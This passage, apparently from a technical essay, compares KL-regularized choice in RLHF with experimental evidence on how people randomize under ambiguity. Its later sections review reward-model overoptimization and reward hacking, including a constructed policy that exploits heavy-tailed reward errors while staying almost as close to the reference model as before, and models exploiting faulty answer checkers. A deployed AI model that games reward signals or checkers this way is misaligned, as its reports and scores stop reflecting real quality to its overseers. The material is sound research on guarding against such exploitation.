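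Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, replies that the bet can also be evaluated in the other order. Once the coin has landed, the agent holds an ordinary bet on one colour, worth 0.380 whichever colour it is, so the coin flip has not raised the bet's value. Raiffa's calculation is right if Nature must set the probabilities before the coin lands, because it cannot make both colours unlikely. If Nature sets them afterwards, it can make the colour picked by the coin unlikely.

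Saito lets each person decide which order applies. A parameter δ, between 0 and 1, is the person's belief that randomizing removes the ambiguity. Suppose a person judges bets by their worst case and thinks the chance of red lies between 0.3 and 0.7. If the experimenter dictates the colour, the bet is worth 0.3, 0.2 less than a bet on the known urn. If the person may choose the colour, the shortfall is only (1 − δ)·0.2. At δ = 1 the shortfall disappears, and a strongly ambiguity-averse person looks ambiguity-neutral.

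Saito also raises two practical objections to Raiffa. First, Ellsberg's questions fixed the colour in advance, so there was nothing to randomize between. Second, a person who slightly prefers red may not go through with a bet on black when the coin toss selects it.

### An adversary who sees the action

The guarantee that comes with a KL penalty depends on the same timing. In Ortega and Lee's game, the adversary moves before the agent draws its action. An adversary who could wait for the draw would damage each action as much as if the agent always took it, which is λ·log(1/p0(a)). The guaranteed reward would then be

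Σ p(a)·[U(a) − λ·log(1/p0(a))]

For the assistant that can ask, act or take a shortcut, with λ = 1, the timing changes which policy is best.

| Policy | Adversary moves before the draw | Adversary moves after the draw |
|---|---|---|
| KL-regularized | 0.297 | −0.566 |
| Always "ask" | −0.105 | −0.105 |
| Always "shortcut" | −1.605 | −1.605 |

The KL-regularized policy loses 0.863, exactly λ times its entropy. The remainder is linear in p, so no mixture can beat the best single action, and the assistant should always ask.

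The errors of a reward model trained in advance belong in the "before" column, since they don't depend on which completion the assistant draws. A swindler who reads the assistant's reply and then exploits its weak point belongs in the "after" column. A user who resubmits a request until the shortcut comes up, which takes about seven attempts on average, in effect belongs there too.

### Would anyone pay for the coin?

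If the assistant's mixture is a hedge, it should be willing to give up as much as 0.402 to keep randomizing rather than commit to "ask". If the mixture comes from effortful deliberation, the assistant should be willing to give something up to get rid of it, and an effortless, reliable way to find the best action would be worth 2.703. In principle, an experiment could therefore test why people randomize by offering to sell them a coin flip and recording whether they pay for it.

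In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to choose between lotteries that depended on the roll of a four-sided die. In one question, the first lottery paid 38 tokens on three faces and 77 on the fourth, while the second paid 16 on two faces and 94 on the other two. Twenty tokens were worth a dollar.

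In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, students chose between lotteries and faced the same questions three times. When the repetitions were far apart and unannounced, 90% of the students changed their answer on at least one question. When the repetitions came in a row and the students knew to expect them, 71% still did. Nearly all the changes were on questions where neither lottery was clearly better. People whose tastes drift, or who stop thinking too early, have little reason to change an answer within seconds. Agranov and Ortoleva concede that a model in which tastes fluctuate from one question to the next could still fit. But 79% of the students who had varied their answers said afterwards that they had done so deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify.

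On some questions, the students could pay one token to have the computer toss a coin between the lotteries, and 29% of them did so at least once. Someone who simply had a favourite at the moment of choosing would not pay for the coin, since it can only deliver the average of the two lotteries, minus the fee. The purchases are weak evidence of how much anyone wanted the coin, because the fee was five cents and only one of 61 rounds counted, so the expected price was less than a tenth of a cent. Agranov and Ortoleva also note that models of bounded rationality allow for buying the coin. Someone who finds comparing lotteries tiring might pay a small fee to stop, so the purchases separate the two explanations less clearly than they first seem to.

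In a follow-up with one question and prizes ten times as large, half the students still varied their answers, about the same share as before. A KL-regularized agent with a fixed λ would have become far more consistent.

*Flipping a coin* (Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker, 2018) found similar behaviour in experiments modelled on university applications. In these experiments, 28% of participants chose differently when they answered the same question twice, and 53% let a free coin flip decide, according to the survey *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022). Germany's admissions clearinghouse asks applicants for several rankings of universities at the same time but counts only one, and 14% of applicants submitted rankings that contradicted each other, with no strategic reason to do so.

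Fudenberg and colleagues cite both sets of experiments as evidence that people sometimes randomize on purpose, but they may do so for reasons other than protection from an adversary. In the working-paper version, Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2014) explain the results by responsibility aversion, a wish not to be the one who decided. The students in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiments knew the lotteries' odds, so they can't have been hedging against ambiguity about them. If they were hedging at all, it was against doubts about what they wanted, which is closer to an adversary who tampers with scores than to one who distorts beliefs.

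The survey also covers an experiment by Cettolin and Riedl that did involve ambiguity, in which about half the participants preferred a 50–50 gamble between a risky option and an ambiguous one to either option by itself. Early results from another experiment in the survey suggest that people who like to randomize over gains dislike doing so over losses. The KL adversary can't explain this reversal, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the KL-regularized policy unchanged.

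People randomize even when they are not nearly indifferent. Agranov and Ortoleva (2023), in *Ranges of Randomization*, let subjects randomize in every row of a list of choices, and most did so in most rows. When choosing between a sure amount and an even chance of $20, subjects on average wanted to randomize for every sure amount from $5.30 to $12, a range that extends past the lottery's average payout of $10.

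### How a new option can help an old one

*Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2019) models this kind of behaviour. In the version that Agranov and Ortoleva describe, an agent has several utility functions for money, without committing to any. For each function, it calculates a lottery's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that is equally good. It values the lottery at the lowest of these amounts, then chooses the mixture of available options with the highest value.

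One example uses two utility functions. In the "needy" one, each dollar up to $10 counts four times as much as each dollar above $10. In the "comfortable" one, each dollar up to $20 counts twice as much as each dollar above $20.

| Option | Needy | Comfortable | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18 for sure | $18.00 | $18.00 | $18.00 |
| A: $10 or $30, equally likely | $20.00 | $17.50 | $17.50 |
| B: $20 with probability 0.95, otherwise nothing | $17.50 | $19.00 | $17.50 |
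| A with probability 0.375, B with probability 0.625 | $18.44 | $18.44 | $18.44 |

If only the sure $18 and A are available, the agent always takes the $18. Adding B raises the probability of A from 0 to 0.375, because each lottery does well where the other does badly. KL-regularized choice with a fixed default can't produce this increase.

Rational inattention can make people choose an existing option more often when a new one is added, as in Dean and Neligh's experiment with red and blue balls. In that experiment, the increase occurred mainly when the existing option was the right answer. Someone who was only hedging, and had learned nothing about the balls on the screen, would have chosen it equally often whether it was right or wrong. Researchers can therefore distinguish hedging from attention by recording choices separately for each state, but not from overall choice frequencies alone.

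### Hedging across an experiment's questions

Experimenters often ask each subject many questions and then pay for one at random, which gives subjects a way to hedge against ambiguity by randomizing across their answers. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022), in *Randomize at Your Own Risk*, tested whether ambiguity-averse people use it. One bag held a red chip and a blue chip, and another held two chips of unknown colours. A winning bet paid €10 on the known bag and €10.20 on the unknown one, so anyone who chose the known bag accepted a smaller prize to avoid ambiguity.

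In the control group, 84 people picked a colour and answered a single question, and 50% chose the known bag. Other groups chose a bag for red and a bag for blue, knowing that only one of the two choices would count. A person who chooses the unknown bag both times has an even chance of €10.20 whatever mix of chips it holds, which is better than an even chance of €10. When the choice that counted was decided by a die roll after the draw from the bags, only 25.3% chose the known bag both times. When the die had been rolled beforehand and the result was in a sealed envelope, 28.7% did.

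People answering at random would also choose the known bag 50% of the time when asked one question, and both times 25% of the time when asked two, but they would produce every pattern of answers equally often. In the working paper, Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), 72 of the 174 people asked two questions chose the unknown bag twice, while only 15 chose it for red but not for blue. Baillon and colleagues favour the explanation that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects treated the experiment as a single decision and relied on the die to hedge, while the rest took each question separately.

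The hedgers seem to have ignored the timing. Saito's argument implies that an envelope that already contains the answer should offer less protection than a die rolled after the draw, yet the two groups did not differ significantly. In a follow-up with 215 people, the unknown bag was filled only after each subject had taken an envelope, so the randomization came before the ambiguous event. The known bag was still 11 percentage points less popular than in the groups with a single question, which suggests that about a quarter of the ambiguity-averse subjects relied on a hedge that should not have worked. The evidence is weak (p = 0.093), partly because the pandemic ended the sessions early.

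When people answered a single question, filling the bag after they had chosen did not make them more ambiguity-averse, so they don't seem to have been mentally tossing coins in the way Raiffa proposed.

This creates a trade-off in measuring ambiguity aversion. A single question shows who is ambiguity-averse but not how strongly, while a long list of questions with random payment can miss nearly half of ambiguity-averse people. In versions with six questions, the people missed mostly looked neutral or weakly averse rather than ambiguity-seeking. The same problem could affect the test in which a late toss decides which of an assistant's two responses counts. The prediction of no change for an ambiguity-averse agent assumed that the requests were unrelated. If an error that hurt one response would help the other, the toss itself would hedge against that error.

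A coin toss between bets on red and blue removes all the ambiguity, because one bet wins exactly when the other loses. Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji (2018), in *Discriminating between Models of Ambiguity Attitude*, studied a coin toss between bets on two separate unknowns. Someone who looks only at the worst case gains nothing from this toss, because both unknowns could turn out badly. An agent with multiplier preferences does gain. If each unknown is equally likely to guarantee a win or a loss, then at θ = 1 either bet is worth 0.380 and the toss between them is worth 0.438. Among subjects who were sensitive to ambiguity, Cubitt and colleagues found more support for models in which such a hedge has value, so on this point the KL adversary describes people better than a pure worst-case rule does.

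### Better odds, more wealth and higher stakes

The KL-adversary model predicts choices less well when the overall prospects improve. Baillon and Placido recruited 78 people in Rotterdam and excluded eight who had repeatedly chosen plainly inferior options, leaving 70. They measured the equivalent probabilities for bets with a €30 prize on their partly unknown urn. The probabilities for a pair of opposite bets should add up to 1 if ambiguity doesn't matter. The sums averaged between 0.94 and 0.97, which indicates mild ambiguity aversion.

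When extra winning colours raised the chance of winning by a known 25 or 50 percentage points, the equivalent probability rose on average by 2 to 4 points more than that. Of the 29 subjects who were ambiguity-averse overall, 5 showed increasing relative aversion, as a fixed penalty θ per nat predicts, and 9 showed constant relative aversion, as a fixed KL budget predicts. The other 15 showed decreasing relative aversion, which is inconsistent with both.

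The average departures were small enough that a tendency to misweigh known probabilities could explain them, although some individuals departed by much more. Baillon and Placido also paid for one random question, which they selected before the experiment to discourage hedging. The later results with sealed envelopes suggest that this precaution does little, so some of the 35 subjects who looked ambiguity-neutral may have been averse.

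Greater wealth need not have the same effect as better odds. Baillon and Placido did not vary subjects' wealth, but they could infer its effect from other answers for the 50 subjects whose attitude to risk did not change with the amounts at stake. They calculated that 14 of these would become more ambiguity-averse as they grew richer, 18 would become less so, and 18 would stay the same. Of the 22 in this group who were risk-averse, 10 would become more ambiguity-averse and only 3 less. For these 22, extra wealth shrinks every difference in utility by the same factor, so it acts like a reduction in the stakes.

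*Stake effects on ambiguity attitudes for gains and losses* (Bouchouicha, Martinsson and colleagues, 2017) varied the size of the stakes. At Addis Ababa University, 83 students could win or lose up to 120 Ethiopian birr, about a fifth to a quarter of a typical participant's monthly spending, and another 62 faced stakes twice as large. The students compared sure amounts with bets on urns of eight numbered balls. In one urn each number appeared once, while in the other some numbers could be missing and others repeated. The main analysis excluded 32 students who tended to value bets less as the odds improved, but including them did not change the pattern of results.

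Doubling the stakes did not significantly change average ambiguity aversion for gains or losses, but it made attitudes more extreme at both ends of the probability scale. When the chance of a gain was large, students became more averse to the unknown urn (p = 0.002). When it was small, they became somewhat more attracted to it, though this result is less certain (p = 0.083). For losses, they instead became more averse at small probabilities and more attracted at large ones.

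A KL adversary with a fixed θ lowers the value of an uncertain bet more as the stakes rise, which fits the result for likely gains. But it can never raise that value, so it can't explain why anyone would prefer the unknown urn. Inattention could explain that preference for unlikely gains, because a person who does not think hard about vague odds may treat them all as middling, which makes small chances look better and large ones look worse. But people should think harder when more money is involved, which would make them more sensitive to differences in the unknown urn's odds, and in this experiment higher stakes made them less sensitive.

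## Evidence from trained language models

Researchers who train language models have mostly studied whether a penalty for moving away from the reference model stops training from exploiting errors in the reward model. This question is more practical than the one laboratory experiments can address, which is why people don't always choose the option that looks best. People can reveal their reasons in these experiments, for instance by paying for a coin flip or by examining the options more carefully when the prize is larger.

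### A penalty compared with stopping early

Gao and colleagues studied reinforcement learning as well as best-of-n sampling. They trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on the scores of a proxy reward model, and the larger gold model judged the results. With d again the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

d·(α − β·log d)

which peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and then falls.

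Gao and colleagues then repeated the training with KL penalties of different strengths. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. It affected the gold score only by making the model settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping the training early would. This is consistent with the formula, because a KL-regularized policy has the highest proxy score available at its divergence, but not necessarily the highest true reward. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to their training settings.

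Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model without a separate reward model. It inverts the softmax formula to use λ·log[p(a)/p0(a)] as an answer's implied reward, and adjusts the language model until these rewards fit people's comparisons of answers. This builds the KL penalty into the method, but quality still declines when training goes too far. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits Gao and colleagues' formula to methods of this kind, using GPT-4's judgements in place of gold scores. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not remove the decline.

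A penalty is still much better than training to the end without one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained a language model on a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median of five runs at the best penalty strength they tried.

| Training | True reward | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 16.37 | – |
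| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

The penalties help mostly by preventing a loss. Training without a penalty lost 7.2 points, while the best penalized run gained less than 0.6 over the reference model. The gap between KL and chi-squared is smaller than the spread among the KL runs. The comparison doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, because it has no unpenalized run that stopped early. It also overstates the benefit of both penalties. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that a developer who does not know the true reward could not have picked the best penalty strength this way.

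### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely for some kinds of error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their argument is about robustness and depends on how often the reward model makes very large mistakes. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx) for every positive t. Financial returns are a standard example, whereas normal distributions are light-tailed.

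The proof constructs a policy. Take every answer that scores above a high threshold t, and raise the total probability of these answers to c/t. They now contribute at least c to the average score. The KL divergence is at most about

(c/t)·log[1/P(U > t)]

where P(U > t) is the probability of such a score under the default. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as the threshold rises.

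Suppose the default gives a score above t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1, so the average score is 1.5. The table uses c = 10.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | Average score | KL, in nats | Chi-squared | Average draws by rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 16.5 | 0.151 | 50,000 | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 16.5 | 0.020 | 500,000 | 1 billion |
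| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 16.5 | 0.0003 | 50 million | 10 trillion |

In the last row, the model behaves as before 99,999 times out of 100,000. If the enormous scores are errors, it is about as useful as the reference model, even though its average score is eleven times as high. Increasing c raises the score without limit, and raising the threshold then brings the divergence back down. So the objective J has no maximum at any λ, because the average of exp(U/λ) under the default distribution is infinite. The KL guarantee doesn't cover errors like these at any λ.

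Setting a target for the KL divergence, as Ziegler's team did, doesn't solve the problem. Kwa and colleagues argue that within a fixed KL limit, a model can raise its score further by making its rare exploits more extreme, and that this will tend to displace improvements in ordinary answers.

The divergence in the chi-squared column grows as the threshold rises, so a chi-squared penalty would rule out these policies. This holds only if the scores have finite variance. If a score under the default exceeded t with probability 1/t^1.5, the chi-squared divergence would also shrink to zero as the threshold rose. A quantilizer's cap is safer because it limits the average of non-negative scores to at most 1/q times the default's average, however heavy the tail.

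The last column poses a problem for the information-cost reading. A policy only 0.0003 nats from the default takes ten trillion draws to reach by rejection sampling, so the KL divergence gives almost no indication of how hard the policy is to find. That difficulty may protect a model when the penalty does not, because reinforcement learning reinforces answers that the model itself produces, and a model in training is unlikely to produce an answer with a default probability of 10⁻¹⁸. The theorem establishes that bad policies with high scores exist, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may not lead to them.

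They also prove a more encouraging result. If the error and the true usefulness are light-tailed and independent, and usefulness has no upper limit, then lowering λ makes the model more and more useful. Independence is a strong condition, and it isn't enough for the errors to average zero at every level of usefulness. In their counterexample, usefulness follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly right, but makes normally distributed errors with variance 4 on answers whose usefulness is between −1 and 1. The very highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers. (Kwa and colleagues state that the average usefulness of these answers approaches 0 as the threshold rises. It actually approaches 1, the top of the affected range, but their point stands, because it does not grow without limit.)

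Real reward models look light-tailed so far. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal, while its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for strings that the larger model overrates. A policy that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original policy and raise the average score by less than 0.03. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and a light-tailed score does not strictly imply a light-tailed error.

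If errors are light-tailed, heavy tails cannot explain why the gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect instead that the errors were not independent of true quality, and that answers with inflated scores tend to have features people dislike. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot account for the success of RLHF.

### The argument from coverage

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue from statistical coverage. People have compared only a limited number of answers, all drawn from the reference model, so the data say little about answers that the reference model rarely gives. How well the data cover a policy p depends on

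C = Σ p(a)²/p0(a)

which is 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence. For the assistant that can ask, act or take a shortcut, C is 3.09 for the KL-regularized policy at λ = 1 and 100 for always taking the shortcut. In their analysis, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy is proportional to C. Learning to do as well as an agent that always takes the shortcut would therefore require about 32 times as many comparisons as matching the KL-regularized policy.

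χPO changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses the logarithm of the ratio p(a)/p0(a), χPO uses the ratio plus its logarithm, which corresponds to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. The chi-squared penalty makes the method more cautious, while the KL penalty keeps every probability above zero, which is needed to invert the formula linking rewards to probabilities. If rewards span a range R, the combined penalty lets the model multiply an answer's default probability by at most about 1 + R/λ, compared with exp(R/λ) under KL alone. For R = 3 and λ = 0.5, these limits are 7 and 403.

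With n comparisons and a suitable λ, χPO's learned policy falls short of any given policy by at most a constant times √(C/n), where C measures the given policy's coverage. For DPO, the shortfall can depend on the worst-covered policy the model could have learned, even when a well-covered policy would be good enough. The constant in χPO's bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, so the bound is more useful for comparing methods than for predicting a particular model's performance.

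Huang and colleagues describe χPO as pessimism in the face of uncertainty, so their argument from coverage is close to the ambiguity-aversion reading. Their argument also gives a rule for setting λ, which the ambiguity-aversion reading alone does not. Under this rule, a developer who doesn't know which policy to compete with makes λ proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons would justify halving λ.

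### Penalizing the states an agent reaches

Laidlaw and colleagues also arrive at a chi-squared penalty, but they start from robustness to a flawed reward. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the reference policy, and leave open how the two differ elsewhere. Let G be a policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference, in standard deviations, and let D = C − 1. They prove that the gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

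(G − √((1 − r²)·D))/r

For the assistant's KL-regularized policy, G is 1.25 and D is 2.09, so the policy is guaranteed to improve on the default if the correlation r is above 0.50. Always taking the shortcut is guaranteed to improve on the default only if r is above 0.70. If the shortcut is actually worth nothing, r is 0.68, so the theorem guarantees improvement for the KL-regularized policy but not for always taking the shortcut. If the shortcut is worth −7, r is negative and the theorem guarantees improvement for neither policy.

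When an agent takes many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the states it visits as well as to its choices in each state. In their simulation of a patient with diabetes, the proxy reward puts too much weight on the price of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time takes actions close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose gradually drifts far outside the healthy range. The table gives the median true reward in four simulations that don't involve a language model, again with the best penalty strength. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

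| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions only | KL, states and actions | Chi-squared, states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

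In glucose control, nearly all the improvement came from including states in the penalty, and the usual penalty on actions did no better than the reference policy. In the grid world, most of the improvement came from replacing KL with chi-squared. Penalizing actions and including states in the penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two methods to differ for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

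### Diversity and exploration

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, extended DPO to other f-divergences to get more varied answers and better-calibrated probabilities, goals that have little to do with information costs, robustness or coverage. They fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on a public set of human preferences and sampled 25 answers to each test prompt.

| Penalty | Accuracy on preferences | Entropy of answers |
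|---|---|---|
| KL(p, p0), the usual penalty | 67.19% | 12.25 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 66.80% | 12.31 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 61.72% | 12.90 |
| KL(p0, p), the reverse | 54.30% | 13.01 |

With the penalty that kept answers most varied, the model matched people's preferences only slightly better than chance. The table has only one row for each penalty, so we can't separate the effect of a penalty's form from the effect of its strength.

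The variety of a policy's actions also doesn't reliably show how cautious it is. KL(p0, p) heavily penalizes a policy that neglects something the default often does, but adds little penalty for a large increase in a rare action. With this penalty at λ = 1, the assistant still asks with probability 0.298, but its probability of taking the shortcut is 0.657, compared with 0.149 under the usual KL penalty.

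Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, analyse a developer who keeps collecting comparisons during training. They make a statistical argument about which answers people should compare next, given how uncertain the estimated rewards are. They observe that the damage from an error in a reward depends on how strongly the policy reacts to it, which they measure by the same ratio of derivatives that Bloedel and colleagues use to describe the response to stakes. The ratio is 1 for KL and below 1 for a mixture of KL and chi-squared. For KL(p0, p), it equals p(a)/p0(a), so the policy reacts most to errors in the rewards of the actions it has already boosted the most relative to p0.

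The loss from imperfect knowledge shrinks quickly for a broad class of penalties with either of Wu and colleagues' two sampling methods. In simulations with ten possible actions and no language model, this loss was smaller with the mixed penalty than with KL alone. However, they measure the loss on the penalized objective, which differs between penalties, so a smaller loss need not mean a higher true reward.

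### Training against explicit ambiguity

Liu, Sun and Zheng keep Laidlaw and colleagues' assumption about correlation but train the agent directly against the worst reward function that satisfies it. The worst case has an exact formula. In standard deviations, the true gain is at least

r·G − √(1 − r²)·√(D − G²)

so the explicit adversary turns back into a penalty, as convex duality would lead us to expect. This bound and the earlier one are positive for exactly the same policies, namely those for which G/√D is greater than √(1 − r²). The two methods therefore agree on which policies are sure to improve on the reference, but they can disagree about which of those is best.

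In experiments that include a language model, Liu, Sun and Zheng report that their method achieves better worst-case rewards than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, with comparable true rewards. Their method optimizes worst-case reward, so this advantage is not surprising. They choose r by comparing worst-case returns, so they don't need the true reward, but they must decide how bad a case to prepare for. One version of the method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. A developer can use it to see which features the agent is most vulnerable to, but it loses much of its advantage when the true reward depends on features that were missing in training.

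Hahami and colleagues summarize earlier experiments with ensembles of reward models, in which penalizing disagreement or using the lowest score reduced the exploitation of reward errors. Using the lowest score can do worse than using the average when the ensemble is small or its members make similar mistakes. Disagreement is also hard to measure, since a variance estimated from five models has a typical error of about 71%. When Liu, Sun and Zheng tested an ensemble on a language model, it brought only a limited improvement over the reference model. An ensemble can therefore supplement the KL penalty, but only to the extent that its members make different mistakes.

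Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, use an adversary for another purpose, to guard against failures when the wording, language or difficulty of a question differs from the model's training data. Their method cuts each answer into segments where the model's next-token prediction was uncertain, and an imaginary adversary gives more weight to the segments with the highest training loss. A KL or chi-squared constraint limits how far the adversary can shift the weights. The method adds this adversary to the usual KL penalty towards the reference model.

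The table compares the two versions with reinforced token optimization (RTO), the method they build on. The first three rows are for Llama3-8B and the last two are for Qwen3-8B. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | RTO | With KL adversary | With chi-squared adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.2 | 77.3 | 78.7 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 18.0 | 18.8 | 22.4 |
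| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.3 | 26.3 | 27.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 87.8 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | 37.8 | 40.5 | 40.0 |

Training took about 16% longer. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the largest gain on MATH-500 is 22 questions. The gains also depend on RTO, which rewards individual tokens. When Jin and colleagues added the adversary to ordinary reinforcement learning instead, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 17.0% to 15.8% with the KL version and to 14.2% with the chi-squared version. The adversary did not improve on RTO when they trained and tested on GSM8K, which fits the adversary's purpose of preparing for unfamiliar questions. None of these results measure caution about the reward, because the adversary reweights the training examples and does not change the rewards.

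### Models trained without the penalty

The developers of GLM-5 and recent Kimi models omit the KL penalty, and Kwa and colleagues' analysis helps explain why this may be safer when a program checks the answers. A reward that is either 0 or 1 has no tail, so a policy can't gain an enormous reward while staying very close to the reference model. A policy with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats from the reference model can raise the pass rate by at most about 1.2 percentage points. A model can still exploit a faulty checker, but only by changing its behaviour often enough to be noticeable.

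Without the KL penalty, λ is zero, and neither the information-cost nor the ambiguity-aversion reading predicts any caution from the training objective. The model may still stay close to its reference, because training ends after a limited number of steps and common algorithms restrict how much the policy can change in each one. Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most of their reinforcement learning experiments and relied on such a restriction, which seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty. A model trained this way can leave a lot of probability on its default behaviour, and so count as cautious by that measure, without any guarantee about its reward.

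Developers' use of a large λ in training does not show that the resulting model is cautious. The language-model experiments described here measured the quality of answers after training. They did not offer a model a choice between known and unknown odds, or test whether it worked harder when a correct answer was worth more. Caplin, Martin and Marx came closer to such a test when they varied the loss function of their X-ray classifier, but they had to retrain the network for each loss function, so their results describe how training responds to incentives, not how a finished model does.
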